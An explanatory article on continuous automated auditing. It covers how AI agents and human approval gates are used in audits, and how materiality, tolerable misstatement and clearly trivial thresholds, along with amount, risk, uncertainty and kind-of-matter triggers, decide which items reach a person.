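# Human approval gates and materiality thresholds in continuous automated auditing

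## Continuous auditing, AI agents and the point where a person approves

In a continuous automated audit, software tests the transactions in a company's records as they occur, or at short intervals, instead of waiting for the end of the year. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps toward a goal without a person instructing them at each step, have begun to take over parts of this work. At an approval gate, the audit stops, for one item or altogether, until a named person decides. Many gates apply above a certain amount of money, which auditors often derive from materiality, the size at which an error would matter to the people who use the accounts.

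### What an audit is for, and who does it

A company's managers prepare its accounts and can have reasons to make the company look healthier than it is. For example, their bonuses may depend on profit, or a bank may call in a loan if the company's debts look too high. Shareholders and lenders rely on the accounts but cannot check the company's invoices. An external auditor, normally an accounting firm that the company pays but that must stay independent of it, examines the evidence and publishes an opinion on whether the accounts contain misstatements large enough to matter. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, including an omission.

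Internal audit serves a different reader. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an independent evaluation of an organisation's governance, risk management and internal controls by auditors with direct access to the board. A control is any step a company takes to prevent errors and fraud, such as a rule that whoever orders goods may not also approve the invoice. Internal auditors, who may be employees or outside contractors, mainly assess whether such controls work, which is a wider question than whether this year's accounts are right.

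Managers also check their own departments. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, divides all this work into three lines: the operating departments, the functions such as compliance that oversee them, and internal audit. The IIA's 2025 guide *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* uses "continuous monitoring" for automated tests that belong to the first two lines and "continuous auditing" for those that belong to the third. External auditors can also run such tests, so continuous auditing in the wider sense covers automated tests run on behalf of any auditor.

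Continuous monitoring and continuous auditing can use identical software. A daily search for duplicate invoices is monitoring when the payables manager runs it to avoid paying twice, and auditing when an auditor runs it to check the payables department's controls. The IIA advises internal auditors to test more where management monitors little. Where management monitors thoroughly, auditors can reduce their own tests and instead examine the monitoring, such as how managers responded to anomalies or who can change the settings. Auditors should not become responsible for management's tests, because they would then be judging their own work. Continuous tests need not run every second. The IIA's examples are daily for duplicate invoices, once per pay period for payroll and monthly for company purchase cards.

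### From alarms on a billing system to AI agents

Continuous auditing goes back to AT&T Bell Laboratories. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, a reprint of their 1991 paper) described a system built there for the internal auditors, who had to deal with large paperless systems running in real time. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) later explained how it worked. Without changing AT&T's billing software, the audit system copied the reports that software already produced, extracted figures from them into a database on a separate workstation, and compared the figures with set standards. One figure might be the number of bills held back because of serious data errors. Other tests checked relationships between figures, such as whether the dollars billed equalled the value of the invoices received, less those that had failed the system's checks, adjusted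 for any change in the value held back. If a figure exceeded its standard, an alarm appeared on the auditor's screen.

Vasarhelyi thought several levels of alarm desirable. Minor alarms would concern faults in the audit system itself, and low-level operational ones would go to operating managers. Higher ones would call in the auditor, and the highest would warn auditors and top management of a serious crisis. He wrote that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set the alarm thresholds, and he expected them to learn by running such a system.

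He hoped for "audit by exception". Tests that auditors normally ran once a year would run every day, and the auditor would step in only when a test produced an exception, meaning an item it marked as breaking a rule or looking unusual. An exception is a query, and many have innocent explanations.

Continuous auditing spread, though it is hard to say how much firms used it. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some continuous auditing techniques, but "some" may mean very few. Meanwhile, auditors were getting used to testing every transaction instead of a sample. Willig and Schreyer (2026), in *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce*, date computer-aided audit tools to around the 1960s and credit commercial packages such as ACL and IDEA with making full-population tests possible in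 many areas. Vasarhelyi later led a project on such tests. According to Rutgers Business School, the eight largest CPA firms sponsored it together with the American and Canadian professional bodies.

Testing every transaction removes the risk that a bad invoice falls outside the sample, but it doesn't fix a test that checks for the wrong thing or a data file that is missing a month. It also flags many transactions as exceptions, which a person or an automated system must then review. The IIA tells newcomers to expect a high volume of these until they have refined their tests and the company has improved its controls.

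AI agents are supposed to do this work. With the older tools, an auditor picks each routine, sets its parameters, runs it and combines the results. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, takes an instruction such as "identify suspicious journal entries", breaks it into steps and calls tools the auditors have approved, feeding the output of one into the next. Willig and Schreyer, auditors at the Swiss Federal Audit Office, illustrate this with one quarter's journal entries, the individual bookings in a ledger. An extraction tool retrieves 15,420 entries, an anomaly detector flags 127 of them, and a risk tool marks 23 of those as high risk and passes them to the auditor.

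Those numbers come from a conceptual diagram, not from measured data. In the diagram, the auditor looks at roughly one entry in 670, and 104 entries that the software flagged as odd never reach a person. Whether this is a reasonable way to save work or a gap in the audit depends on what those 104 entries contain.

### One invoice, from the ledger to the record

Suppose a pump supplier sends a company an invoice and the payables department enters it in the accounts. Overnight, the audit software copies the entry, along with the purchase order, the delivery note and the payment status. Every later step depends on this copy, so if it leaves out one warehouse, no test will find an error there.

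The software then runs its tests. One test compares each invoice with earlier ones from the same supplier, and it finds an invoice from eleven days before with the same amount and purchase order. Only the invoice numbers differ, by a letter at the end. The software marks the new invoice as an exception. The supplier may have delivered the pumps in two equal lots and billed for each. It may instead have re-sent an unpaid invoice that a clerk booked again, or somebody may be stealing.

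An AI agent now opens both invoices, searches for a second delivery note, finds none and asks the payables department for one. If the department sent a matching note, the agent might have permission to close the exception and record the reason. Instead, the department replies that the second lot "probably" arrived with the first and sends no document.

The audit team has already decided which items the agent may close and which must wait for a person. It might hold every item above a set amount, a limit called a gate threshold. A team can also set a gate threshold on a risk score or a running total. The pump invoice is over the limit, so it stops at the gate, and an audit manager receives the documents, the correspondence and the agent's proposed conclusion. She can agree that the company has booked one purchase twice, which overstates both what it bought and what it owes. She can also reject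 the finding, ask the supplier directly for confirmation, or have the agent recheck all of that supplier's invoices. Her decision becomes a sign-off once she records it and takes responsibility for it. The record should show what she saw, why she decided as she did, and what steps the agent took. Willig and Schreyer interpret the international auditing standards as requiring a trail that lets an experienced auditor understand the work and its basis.

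*Agentic AI*, an article by EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, describes nearly the same sequence. Agents take in a client's transactions every day, reconcile them across ledgers, flag anomalies and request evidence from the client's systems. They record every action and pass only unresolved items to the audit team. EY presents this as something such a system "could" do. If the agent itself decides which items are resolved and wrongly accepts a weak explanation, the item won't be passed to the person who might have caught the mistake.

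### Approving a finding and approving a payment

The term "approval gate" also refers to a payment control that companies used long before they had AI agents. A payables system will often hold an invoice until a manager with enough authority releases the money. That manager's decision about whether to pay is one of the company's own controls, whereas the audit manager in the pump case decides what the audit should conclude. The company may have paid both invoices by the time she sees them, and her sign-off neither releases money nor recovers it.

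The two decisions can differ for the same invoice. Suppose the second lot of pumps did arrive. The company owes the money and should pay, but if one clerk both entered and approved the invoice, the auditor still has a finding, which the IIA defines as a gap between the criteria for an activity and its actual condition. Conversely, if the company pays the duplicate but recovers the money and corrects the books before the year closes, the year-end accounts are right even though the payment was a mistake.

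Keeping the approval of audit conclusions separate from the approval of payments also protects the auditor's independence, since an auditor who releases payments is operating a control that she will later have to test. Early designs moved toward combining the two. Vasarhelyi and Halper expected that probes inside the company's systems would eventually monitor them and "intervene when needed". Software that can block a payment is in effect part of the company's controls, whoever installed it, so someone else has to audit it.

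### How far the large firms had got by late 2026

EY, KPMG, PwC and Deloitte audit most of the world's large listed companies, and their announcements can give the impression that agents already run those audits. Most of the table below comes from a 2026 survey of the four firms by Christopher Alkan, a journalist writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA. The entries on trials come from ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, and the entry on PwC's current use comes from Cohn's *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* (2026).

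| Firm | In use | Announced or on trial |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Agents in EY Canvas, its audit platform, since April 2026. They help assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients and answer questions with references | Agents that gather evidence and prepare workpapers, due later in 2026; agent support for all audit activities by 2028 |
| KPMG | Agents in Clara, its audit platform | A trial of agents working in parallel with human auditors, with 20 more companies to follow |
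| PwC | Growing use of AI, with controls on the technology | An end-to-end, AI-integrated process for audits of calendar 2026; a trial similar to KPMG's |
| Deloitte | Headstart, an AI tool, across its Dutch practice | Headstart support for virtually all Dutch statutory audits |

Deloitte also launched an agent platform called Zora in 2025. Alkan lists it with the other firms' audit systems but gives no example of its use in an audit.

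EY has published the most impressive figures. In its 7 April release, EY (2026) described agents as powering 160,000 audit engagements, and CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network* adds 130,000 staff and more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal-entry data a year. These figures measure the size of the platform to which EY added the agents, not how many audits rely on the agents' work. The tasks in the table's first row are mostly coordination, and a badly assigned task does limited harm. Agents that gather evidence could do more harm because an auditor's opinion rests on that evidence, but according to Alkan, EY had not yet released them.

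Alkan concludes that the pilot phase is over, but Willig and Schreyer think the integration of agents into audit work is still in its early stages, and they note that comprehensive public case studies are scarce. Alkan may well be right about the tools that manage an audit, but the more cautious view fits the evidence better for the testing itself. KPMG's head of audit in the UK told ITPro that the technology could not yet scale to thousands of audits and that many companies' data were not clean enough for it. ITPro also reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way in 2026, but only 30% used it for audit testing or for writing test scripts.

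Still, the firms are building toward agents that do the testing, and they promise that people will stay in charge. EY calls this "human-led, agent-operated". The value of that promise depends on which items reach a person and what that person can notice. Grant Thornton, a smaller competitor with its own reasons to question the race, has doubts about what that person can notice. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Grant Thornton* (2026), a Greek press report that draws on the Financial Times, reports the view of the firm's head of digital technology that it is not enough for an auditor to take over at the last stage of a job an agent has done almost entirely, because a basic error from the start may by then be impossible to spot.

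The pump invoice could have gone wrong in this way. If the agent had mistaken another delivery note for the missing one, it might have sent the audit manager a tidy but incorrect file, and she might have signed it. Adding approval gates would give her more files to review and less time for each. This raises the questions of which items should stop for a person and whether stopping them helps.

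## Materiality and the amounts auditors derive from it

An audit team must choose a dollar threshold before it can hold items above that amount for human review. External auditors usually start from materiality, a legal concept that doesn't specify a number, and derive several dollar amounts from it, each for a different purpose.

### The reasonable investor test

The American definition comes from a takeover dispute. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of the voting shares of TSC Industries, and five of its nominees joined TSC's board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement left out facts about National's control over TSC and how good the terms were. The law prohibited such statements from omitting a "material" fact, so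 the courts had to decide what made a fact material.

In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. Nobody has to prove that the fact would have changed the vote, only that a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected an appeals court's broader test, which included every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important, because it thought managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information.

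The statement hadn't told shareholders that National's president also chaired TSC's board, but it had disclosed National's 34% holding in TSC and that National had nominated half of TSC's ten directors. The Court thought reasonable people could disagree about whether the chairmanship added much to this total mix, so it overturned the ruling that had favoured Northway. The same omission might well have been material in a statement that disclosed less.

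The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, adopted the Court's test. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, auditors plan their work to find misstatements that would be material to a reasonable investor, alone or in combination. Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), misstatements are material if they "could reasonably be expected to influence" the economic decisions users make based on the accounts.

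The American test concerns investors' decisions, while the international one concerns the decisions of users as a group, which can include lenders. The international wording also seems to require a lower likelihood of influence, because "could" sounds closer to the "might" that the Supreme Court rejected, but "reasonably be expected" removes much of that difference. It would be hard to name a misstatement that is clearly material under one test and immaterial under the other.

 

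Both boards assume the same sort of reader. The IAASB lets auditors assume that users know something about business, study the accounts with reasonable care and accept that some figures are estimates. One supplier who would be upset by a $5,000 error is not a reason to lower the materiality threshold.

These definitions are likely to last a few more years. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) kept the international wording in its *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 320* (2026), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB will start revising the international standard in 2027 and aims to finish in 2029, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

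### Choosing a benchmark and a percentage

Neither software nor auditors planning their work can apply the reasonable investor test directly. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to express overall materiality as a specified amount.

Brackwell, an invented manufacturer of dairy equipment with shares listed in the United States, makes a pre-tax profit of $20m. Its auditor sets overall materiality at 5% of that, or $1m. This percentage and the others used for Brackwell below are illustrative, and neither board prescribes a percentage.

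The auditor first chooses a benchmark, which should be a figure that readers of the accounts care about. In a for-profit company, this is often profit before tax, but readers may care more about assets if lenders provide all of the company's finance. The auditor then chooses a percentage of it. The IAASB gives the examples of 5% of profit before tax for a manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or total expenses for a non-profit organisation, and adds that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate.

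Auditors normally apply a lower percentage to revenue than to profit because revenue is much larger. If Brackwell had revenue of $400m, its overall materiality of $1m would be 0.25% of revenue. An auditor who used the 1% from the non-profit example would set materiality at $4m and could miss errors equal to a fifth of the year's profit.

Profit can also be a poor benchmark. Suppose a fire closes Brackwell's main factory and profit drops to $2m for one year. Five percent of profit is then $100,000, although the company's size and most of its transactions have hardly changed. In such a case, the IAASB's guidance allows the auditor to use a normalised profit based on past results. If profit is always volatile, the auditor can use revenue or gross profit instead.

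CPA Ireland's article *Materiality and Its Practicalities* advises auditors to use the lower percentages when they assess the risk as high. According to the article, some auditors average three or four benchmarks, which might suit a first-year audit but is a poor replacement for judgement once the auditor knows the company. Two competent auditors could therefore calculate different amounts for Brackwell, and any gate threshold derived from those amounts would also differ.

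### What auditors choose in practice

American companies' audit reports rarely reveal these amounts, so for a long time researchers had to infer them. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) uses the actual figures, taken from documents that the eight largest accounting firms had submitted to PCAOB inspectors. The sample covers 2,150 companies inspected between 2005 and 2015, some in several years, for a total of 4,284 observations.

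Auditors most often set materiality at five percent of pre-tax income, but the amounts varied substantially around that figure. Auditors used different benchmarks, adjusted them in different ways and applied different percentages. Pre-tax income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts, and the weight of each depended on factors such as the company's financial performance.

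The companies differed greatly in size, so measures of size would explain most of the variation in almost any amount that grows with a company. Two auditors could still disagree considerably about Brackwell, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a formula could do 90% of the auditor's job.

The researchers also compared each auditor's amount with a normal range for the company. Amounts near the top of the range, which they called "looser", were associated with fewer audit hours, lower fees and smaller proposed corrections to the accounts. In extreme cases, they were also associated with more restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. One would expect this pattern if higher amounts led auditors to look less hard. However, the amounts were not assigned at random, so some other feature of these audits may explain part of the pattern. PCAOB inspectors also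 choose audits that they consider risky, which could bias the findings. The researchers tested for this bias and found the results reassuring, but could not rule it out.

In their review of the wider research, Litlabø and colleagues likewise conclude that pre-tax income, often adjusted, remains the most common benchmark, and that lower materiality amounts lead to more audit effort and better audits. In an automated audit, whoever raises the amount also reduces the work, and may be tempted to raise it for that reason.

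### Tolerable misstatement and the clearly trivial amount

An auditor tests revenue, inventory, supplier invoices and other areas separately. If she designed every test to catch only errors of $1m or more, she could miss several smaller ones that together exceed overall materiality. The PCAOB therefore requires her to plan the tests around a lower amount, called tolerable misstatement. She sets it so that the errors she misses and those the company leaves uncorrected are unlikely to add up to a material total.

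Brackwell's auditor uses $750,000, or 75% of overall materiality. Fieldguide, a company that sells audit software, suggests that most audit seniors would name 75%, often without a good risk-based reason. This is a vendor's impression, not a survey finding, but setting the amount by habit is a real danger. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider errors found in earlier years, and the IAASB warns that setting the amount is not a simple mechanical calculation. If Brackwell's auditor had found many payables errors last year, she would have reason to go below $750,000.

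In the international standards, the near equivalent of tolerable misstatement is performance materiality. It addresses what the XRB calls "aggregation risk", the probability that undetected and uncorrected misstatements together exceed overall materiality. A lower planning amount reduces this risk but cannot remove it. For example, two undetected errors of $600,000 are each below Brackwell's tolerable misstatement, but together they total $1.2m.

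Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the auditor also keeps a list of the misstatements she finds, except those that are clearly trivial, and may set an amount below which she treats a misstatement as clearly trivial. For Brackwell this amount is $50,000. An error of $400,000 is below overall materiality but above this amount, so the auditor lists it and tells management so that they can correct it.

Clearly trivial errors must be inconsequential in size, nature and circumstances, both individually and when added together. If there is any doubt, the error is not clearly trivial. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on evaluating misstatements, contains the same rule and requires auditors to document the amount below which they treat errors as clearly trivial.

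This rule limits how an AI agent should handle small exceptions. Suppose the agent finds a possible duplicate invoice for $12,000 and can't establish the cause. It can't close the exception as clearly trivial just because $12,000 is less than $50,000, since the nature of the matter is still unknown.

| Amount | Brackwell's figure | How the auditor got it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | $1,000,000 | 5% of pre-tax profit | Judging the accounts as a whole |
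| Tolerable misstatement | $750,000 | 75% of overall materiality | Planning tests of particular accounts |
| Clearly trivial amount | $50,000 | 5% of overall materiality | Deciding which errors need not go on the list |

The auditor may also need lower amounts for sensitive areas. If Brackwell buys parts from a firm owned by its chief executive's brother, investors might care about an error there that they would ignore elsewhere. The PCAOB expects a separate materiality level for such transactions. The auditor must also revise her amounts if the year turns out very differently from the forecast.

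The FRC calls a misstatement factual when there is no doubt about it, as with a duplicate invoice. It calls others judgmental, such as an unreasonable estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. Projected misstatements are the auditor's estimate of the errors in a whole population, based on those in a sample. Using software to test every invoice reduces the need to project from a sample, but it doesn't make an estimate of future bad debts more certain.

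### Brackwell's invoices and the $50,000 line

Brackwell receives 200,000 supplier invoices a year, worth $300m. Only 600 are for $50,000 or more, and these total $60m. The other 199,400 total $240m, an average of about $1,200.

An audit team could use the clearly trivial amount as a gate threshold for invoices. A person would review 600 invoices a year, or two or three each working day, and the agent would handle the rest. The reviewer would see 0.3% of the invoices, which account for 20% of the money.

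But the $50,000 was meant for errors, and the team would be applying it to transactions. An invoice for $90,000 may be correct. An invoice for $400,000 that a clerk entered as $4,000 would pass below the gate with an error of $396,000, and an invoice that nobody entered would never reach the gate. The transactions below $50,000 also total $240m, so errors in less than half a percent of that amount would reach overall materiality.

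### Why 5% is only a starting point

In the late 1990s, more American companies were using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, responded with guidance in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). The bulletin describes a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4%. Because no item is wrong by more than 5%, management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The staff said that they may not assume this. It did not object to using 5% as a first step, but found no basis in law or the accounting literature for relying on it alone.

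The staff listed nine considerations that can make a small misstatement material. Five of them involve a threshold that the misstatement helps the company cross. The misstatement may turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations, make the company appear to comply with a regulation or a loan agreement, or trigger a bonus for management.

Suppose Brackwell's bank can demand repayment of a loan if pre-tax profit falls below $19.98m. Brackwell reports $20m, but one error has overstated profit by $40,000, so the true figure is $19.96m. The error is 0.2% of profit and below the clearly trivial amount, but it conceals that the bank can demand repayment, which an investor would want to know.

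The remaining considerations are whether the error hides a change in a trend, affects a part of the business that investors regard as important, conceals an unlawful transaction, or concerns something the company could have measured precisely. A $40,000 error in a bank balance is harder to excuse than one in an estimate of future warranty claims. The staff said their list was not exhaustive, and the PCAOB's longer list for auditors adds, among other things, errors that affect the price of a business. If a buyer pays eight times annual profit, a $40,000 overstatement of profit adds $320,000 to the price.

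Intent also matters. Suppose Brackwell's finance director deliberately holds back $45,000 of December invoices until January. According to the SEC staff, her intent can be strong evidence that the misstatement is material, because she presumably thought the amount would matter to investors, but it doesn't automatically make the misstatement material. Even an immaterial misstatement of this kind may be illegal, since American law requires listed companies to keep reasonably detailed and accurate books. An auditor who discovers an illegal act may have to make sure the board's audit committee knows about it, whatever its effect on the accounts.

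The staff also warned against letting errors cancel out. If Brackwell overstated both revenue and expenses by $1.5m, its profit would be right but its revenue could still be materially wrong. Audit software that adds up only the effects on profit would show a total of zero.

The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a Commission rule, but the PCAOB's standard also requires auditors to consider qualitative factors when they evaluate uncorrected errors.

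The PCAOB accepts that auditors can't ordinarily design tests to find misstatements that are material only because of their nature. The 2010 international standard says the same, but the XRB, in its slightly narrower 2026 wording, accepts only that auditors can't design tests to find *all* of them. Auditors therefore plan their work mainly around size, then consider the nature of any errors they find.

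An approval gate based only on amounts can miss small errors that matter for other reasons. In a conventional audit, the person who finds a $40,000 error can notice that it involves the chief executive's brother. If an agent closes everything below $50,000, no one may notice the connection, and the later evaluation of errors will not include that error.

### A small error and a serious weakness

Auditors judge a weakness in a company's controls differently from an error in its accounts. Under the PCAOB standard for this evaluation, AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, and on how large that misstatement could be. It doesn't depend on whether a misstatement has occurred.

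Suppose Brackwell's audit software finds a $900 invoice from a supplier that does not exist. The misstatement is tiny, but the software then finds that one clerk can add new suppliers and approve any invoice below $50,000 without a second signature. The clerk could have submitted hundreds of such invoices, and the weakness could affect the 199,400 invoices that total $240m.

The likely loss is far less than $240m, because most of those invoices come from real suppliers and other controls may catch some of the false ones. A monthly comparison of spending with budget, for example, might reveal a large fraud but not a small one. The auditor has to estimate how much could plausibly be lost despite those controls. If that amount is $1m or more, the weakness is serious even if only $900 has been taken so far.

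The PCAOB also forbids auditors to assume that an error or fraud is an isolated event. An auditor who finds the $900 invoice should therefore ask about the clerk's other invoices and who else has the same access. This matters especially to internal auditors, for whom overall materiality is a less useful guide.

An approval gate based on the size of the error would let the $900 invoice through. To catch it, the audit team would have to program the gate to detect the weakness behind the invoice, or require a person to review every invented supplier regardless of the amount.

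## What a gate can test: amount, risk, uncertainty and kind of matter

Materiality applies to a company's accounts as a whole, but an approval gate has to sort individual items. Brackwell's overall materiality of $1m doesn't determine whether a person should look at a $30,000 invoice. The audit team has to base that decision on a feature of the invoice that software can check, such as its amount, and whichever feature they choose, the gate will miss some errors.

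### The size of a transaction and the size of its error

Suppose Brackwell's books show an invoice at $50,000. If that figure is too high, the error can't exceed $50,000, because at worst Brackwell owed nothing. If it is too low, the correct amount might be $80,000 or $800,000, and the recorded amount doesn't limit the error.

Let B be the amount in the books and T the correct amount, which is zero or more. An overstatement is B − T, which cannot exceed B. A gate with a threshold of G holds every item for which B is at least G, so no item that passes can be overstated by G or more. An understatement is T − B, which has no upper limit, and the more a clerk understates an invoice, the more likely it is to pass.

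A gate on amounts therefore protects mainly against overstatement, and only for one item at a time. Companies that want to look healthy tend to overstate their sales and understate their debts, so such a gate works better for Brackwell's sales invoices than for its supplier invoices. Auditors have long distinguished between the two kinds of misstatement. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) repeat that the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement.

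A team can also set the gate on an estimate of the error. Software can multiply the quantity on a delivery note by the price in the purchase order, then compare the result with the entry in the books. The gate would pass a $90,000 invoice that differs from this estimate by $200, but stop a $4,000 entry for a $400,000 order. This is usually a better test than the recorded amount, but it needs a second document that is correct. If a buyer typed the wrong price into the purchase order and the supplier billed that price, the estimated error is zero.

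### Four triggers and three cases

A trigger is a condition that sends an item to a person, and audit teams can choose among four kinds. An amount trigger applies when the recorded amount or the estimated error reaches a set figure. A risk-score trigger applies when an item has a high enough combined score for warning signs such as a new supplier, a changed bank account or an entry made on a Sunday. An uncertainty trigger applies when the agent can't reach a conclusion with enough confidence or the evidence conflicts. A kind-of-matter trigger applies to a whole category, such as dealings with directors, however small the amount.

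Three cases at Brackwell show how these tests differ. In the first, Brackwell receives a correct $180,000 invoice for stainless steel from a supplier it has used for ten years, with a matching order and delivery note. In the second, it pays $6,000 to a consultancy that one of its directors owns. In the third, a contractor repairs the factory roof in December for $300,000, but the bill hasn't arrived when the financial year ends on 31 December, and nobody records the debt. Brackwell's accounts therefore understate its costs and overstate its profit by $300,000.

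| Trigger | $180,000 steel invoice | $6,000 to a director's company | $300,000 unrecorded repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of $50,000 or more | Stops | Passes | No item to stop |
| Risk score | Probably passes | Stops only if the score covers ownership or some other warning sign | No item to stop |
| Agent's uncertainty | Passes | Passes if the paperwork is tidy | No item to stop |
| Kind of matter | Passes | Stops if the software can identify the owner | No item to stop |

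The amount trigger sends the steel invoice to a person, who finds nothing wrong. Her check still has some value, because nobody knew beforehand that the invoice was right, and an error in it could have been large. But reviewers would probably find nothing wrong with most of the 600 invoices above Brackwell's threshold.

If the consultancy is an old supplier with a signed contract and regular invoices, its risk score could be low, and the agent would have no reason for doubt because all the documents agree. Of the four triggers, only the kind of matter fits the problem, and it works only if the software can recognise the matter. If the consultancy is in the name of the director's husband, comparing supplier names with the list of directors' companies will not reveal the connection.

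No trigger can stop the roof repair until the audit team creates an item for it. To create one, the team can, for example, have the software list work orders that have no invoice, ask regular suppliers for statements of what Brackwell owes them, or examine the payments Brackwell makes in January and February. If Brackwell pays the contractor on 20 January, the $300,000 payment becomes an item, and the amount trigger stops it. A reviewer can then see that the contractor did the work in December. The team finds the error three weeks late, but before Brackwell publishes its accounts.

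The team could also place a gate on a stage of the audit, so that it applies regardless of any entry in the books. For example, the agent might not be allowed to close its work on supplier debts until a person has looked at the results of the search for unrecorded ones.

### Control points in the British guidance

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), allows for both kinds of gate. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published in March 2026 for the accounting-firm teams that develop these tools, uses the term "control point" for a moment when a person oversees an agent. A control point occurs when the system meets specified criteria, such as finishing an intermediate result, being about to take a certain action, or having run for a certain time. The person may then check the result, authorise the action, stop the system or choose its next step. A control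 point is an approval gate if the system must wait for the person's answer.

The FRC's three example criteria concern the agent's work, not the company's transactions, and none is an amount of money. They can reveal faults that no single item would. The guidance warns, for instance, that an agent may gradually lose track of its goal during a long job, because the system compresses earlier instructions to fit the model's text limit. An agent told to close only exceptions with a delivery note might gradually start accepting emails that promise one. Each closure could look reasonable on its own, but a person who had to check a selection after every 500 closures could notice the change.

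The FRC leaves the placement of control points to professional judgement, which depends on the tool's main weaknesses, how far a person could correct them, and the harm to the audit if nobody noticed an error. It also notes that the person's decision is an input to the system and can be wrong, for instance if they don't understand the task or lack the technical knowledge.

Because the behaviour of language models is not fully predictable, the guidance recommends complementing them with fixed rules, which can define when the system needs a person's authorisation. If the instruction to stop payments like the one to the director's company exists only in the agent's prompt, it works only when the model detects the connection and follows the instruction. A separate program that compares every supplier with a list of directors' interests would miss such a payment only if the list were incomplete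 or wrong.

### A score threshold and doubtful cases

In a hypothetical example from the FRC, an accounting firm builds a contract-review tool that combines a risk score with an uncertainty trigger. Auditors often test a company's revenue by reading a sample of its sales contracts, because the terms determine when the company may count a sale. The firm builds the tool to choose contracts with a higher risk of error.

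The tool first divides each contract into passages and labels each one so that later steps can cite it. A language model then extracts certain content from every contract, using a prompt that specialists wrote in advance. Some of this content is a warning sign whenever it appears, such as a refund, a bonus, a payment that depends on a future event, or a contract length above a set limit.

Other content needs interpretation. The model might have to judge whether a sale of equipment with five years of maintenance contains two separate promises, which the seller would have to account for separately. The model answers each such question in response to a separate prompt. An ordinary calculation then combines all the signs into a score for the contract, and auditors test contracts that score above a threshold. They can see which signs contributed to each score.

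The prompts also tell the model to refer a passage to an auditor when it isn't confident about what to extract or how to evaluate it. The tool uses the auditor's answer in the score, whereas the threshold determines which contracts go to an auditor for testing.

Suppose Brackwell sells a milking parlour with five years of maintenance and a right to a refund. In an invented scoring scheme, the refund adds three points, the long term adds two, and doubt about whether the contract contains separate promises adds up to four. Auditors test any contract that scores more than five. The refund and the long term bring this contract to exactly five. If the model flags the maintenance as a possible separate promise and adds two points, an auditor tests the contract. If it treats the equipment and maintenance as a single promise, it adds nothing and the score doesn't trigger a test. The model refers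 the contract to an auditor only if it detects that the question is difficult, so a confident misreading doesn't trigger a referral either.

By default, nobody checks each contract's classification. The auditor only considers whether the overall result fits what she knows about the company and watches for problems while testing the selected contracts. The hypothetical firm therefore relies heavily on testing before release. It tests each prompt separately, includes ambiguous contracts to see whether the model flags them for human review, and checks whether real and invented combinations of warning signs produce sensible scores.

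Another example in the same guidance requires much closer human review. A tool summarises board minutes, but the auditor must still read the minutes herself because the firm doubts that current models can produce consistently good summaries. Having auditors read every contract would also catch more errors, but it would remove much of the benefit of a tool meant to decide which contracts they should read.

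The warning signs that the FRC names don't include contract value, so a score based only on them would be the same for a $5,000 contract and a $5m contract with the same terms. A team could include value in the score, or add a separate amount trigger so that the largest contracts always go to an auditor. The separate trigger is easier to explain because it applies however few other warning signs a contract has.

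### What American rules require for flagged and unflagged items

The FRC warns that auditors may wrongly believe they are not responsible for contracts below the threshold. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments address the same danger in three new paragraphs of AS 2301, its standard on how auditors respond to risks of misstatement. The paragraphs cover tests of details, in which an auditor examines details of particular items in an account, such as dates, amounts or contract terms.

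The PCAOB had found that auditors were using software to identify items for investigation. They might look for all sales above a certain amount, entries by certain people, or sales whose shipping and invoice dates didn't match. Such a search can produce hundreds of items. Under the new rules, an auditor who identifies items that need further investigation should determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls.

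The rules don't require a separate investigation of every item. If many customers' payments differ from their invoices, the auditor may be able to deal with the differences as a group, provided that exchange rates are the only cause, the contracts allow the differences, and the company has accounted for them correctly. Grouping may not be appropriate if the items are unrelated. An agent that closes 300 exceptions under the heading "timing difference" would need evidence that they share a cause.

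The auditor should also determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the unselected items in the account contain a misstatement that is material, alone or combined with others. If so, she must perform further tests that address this risk.

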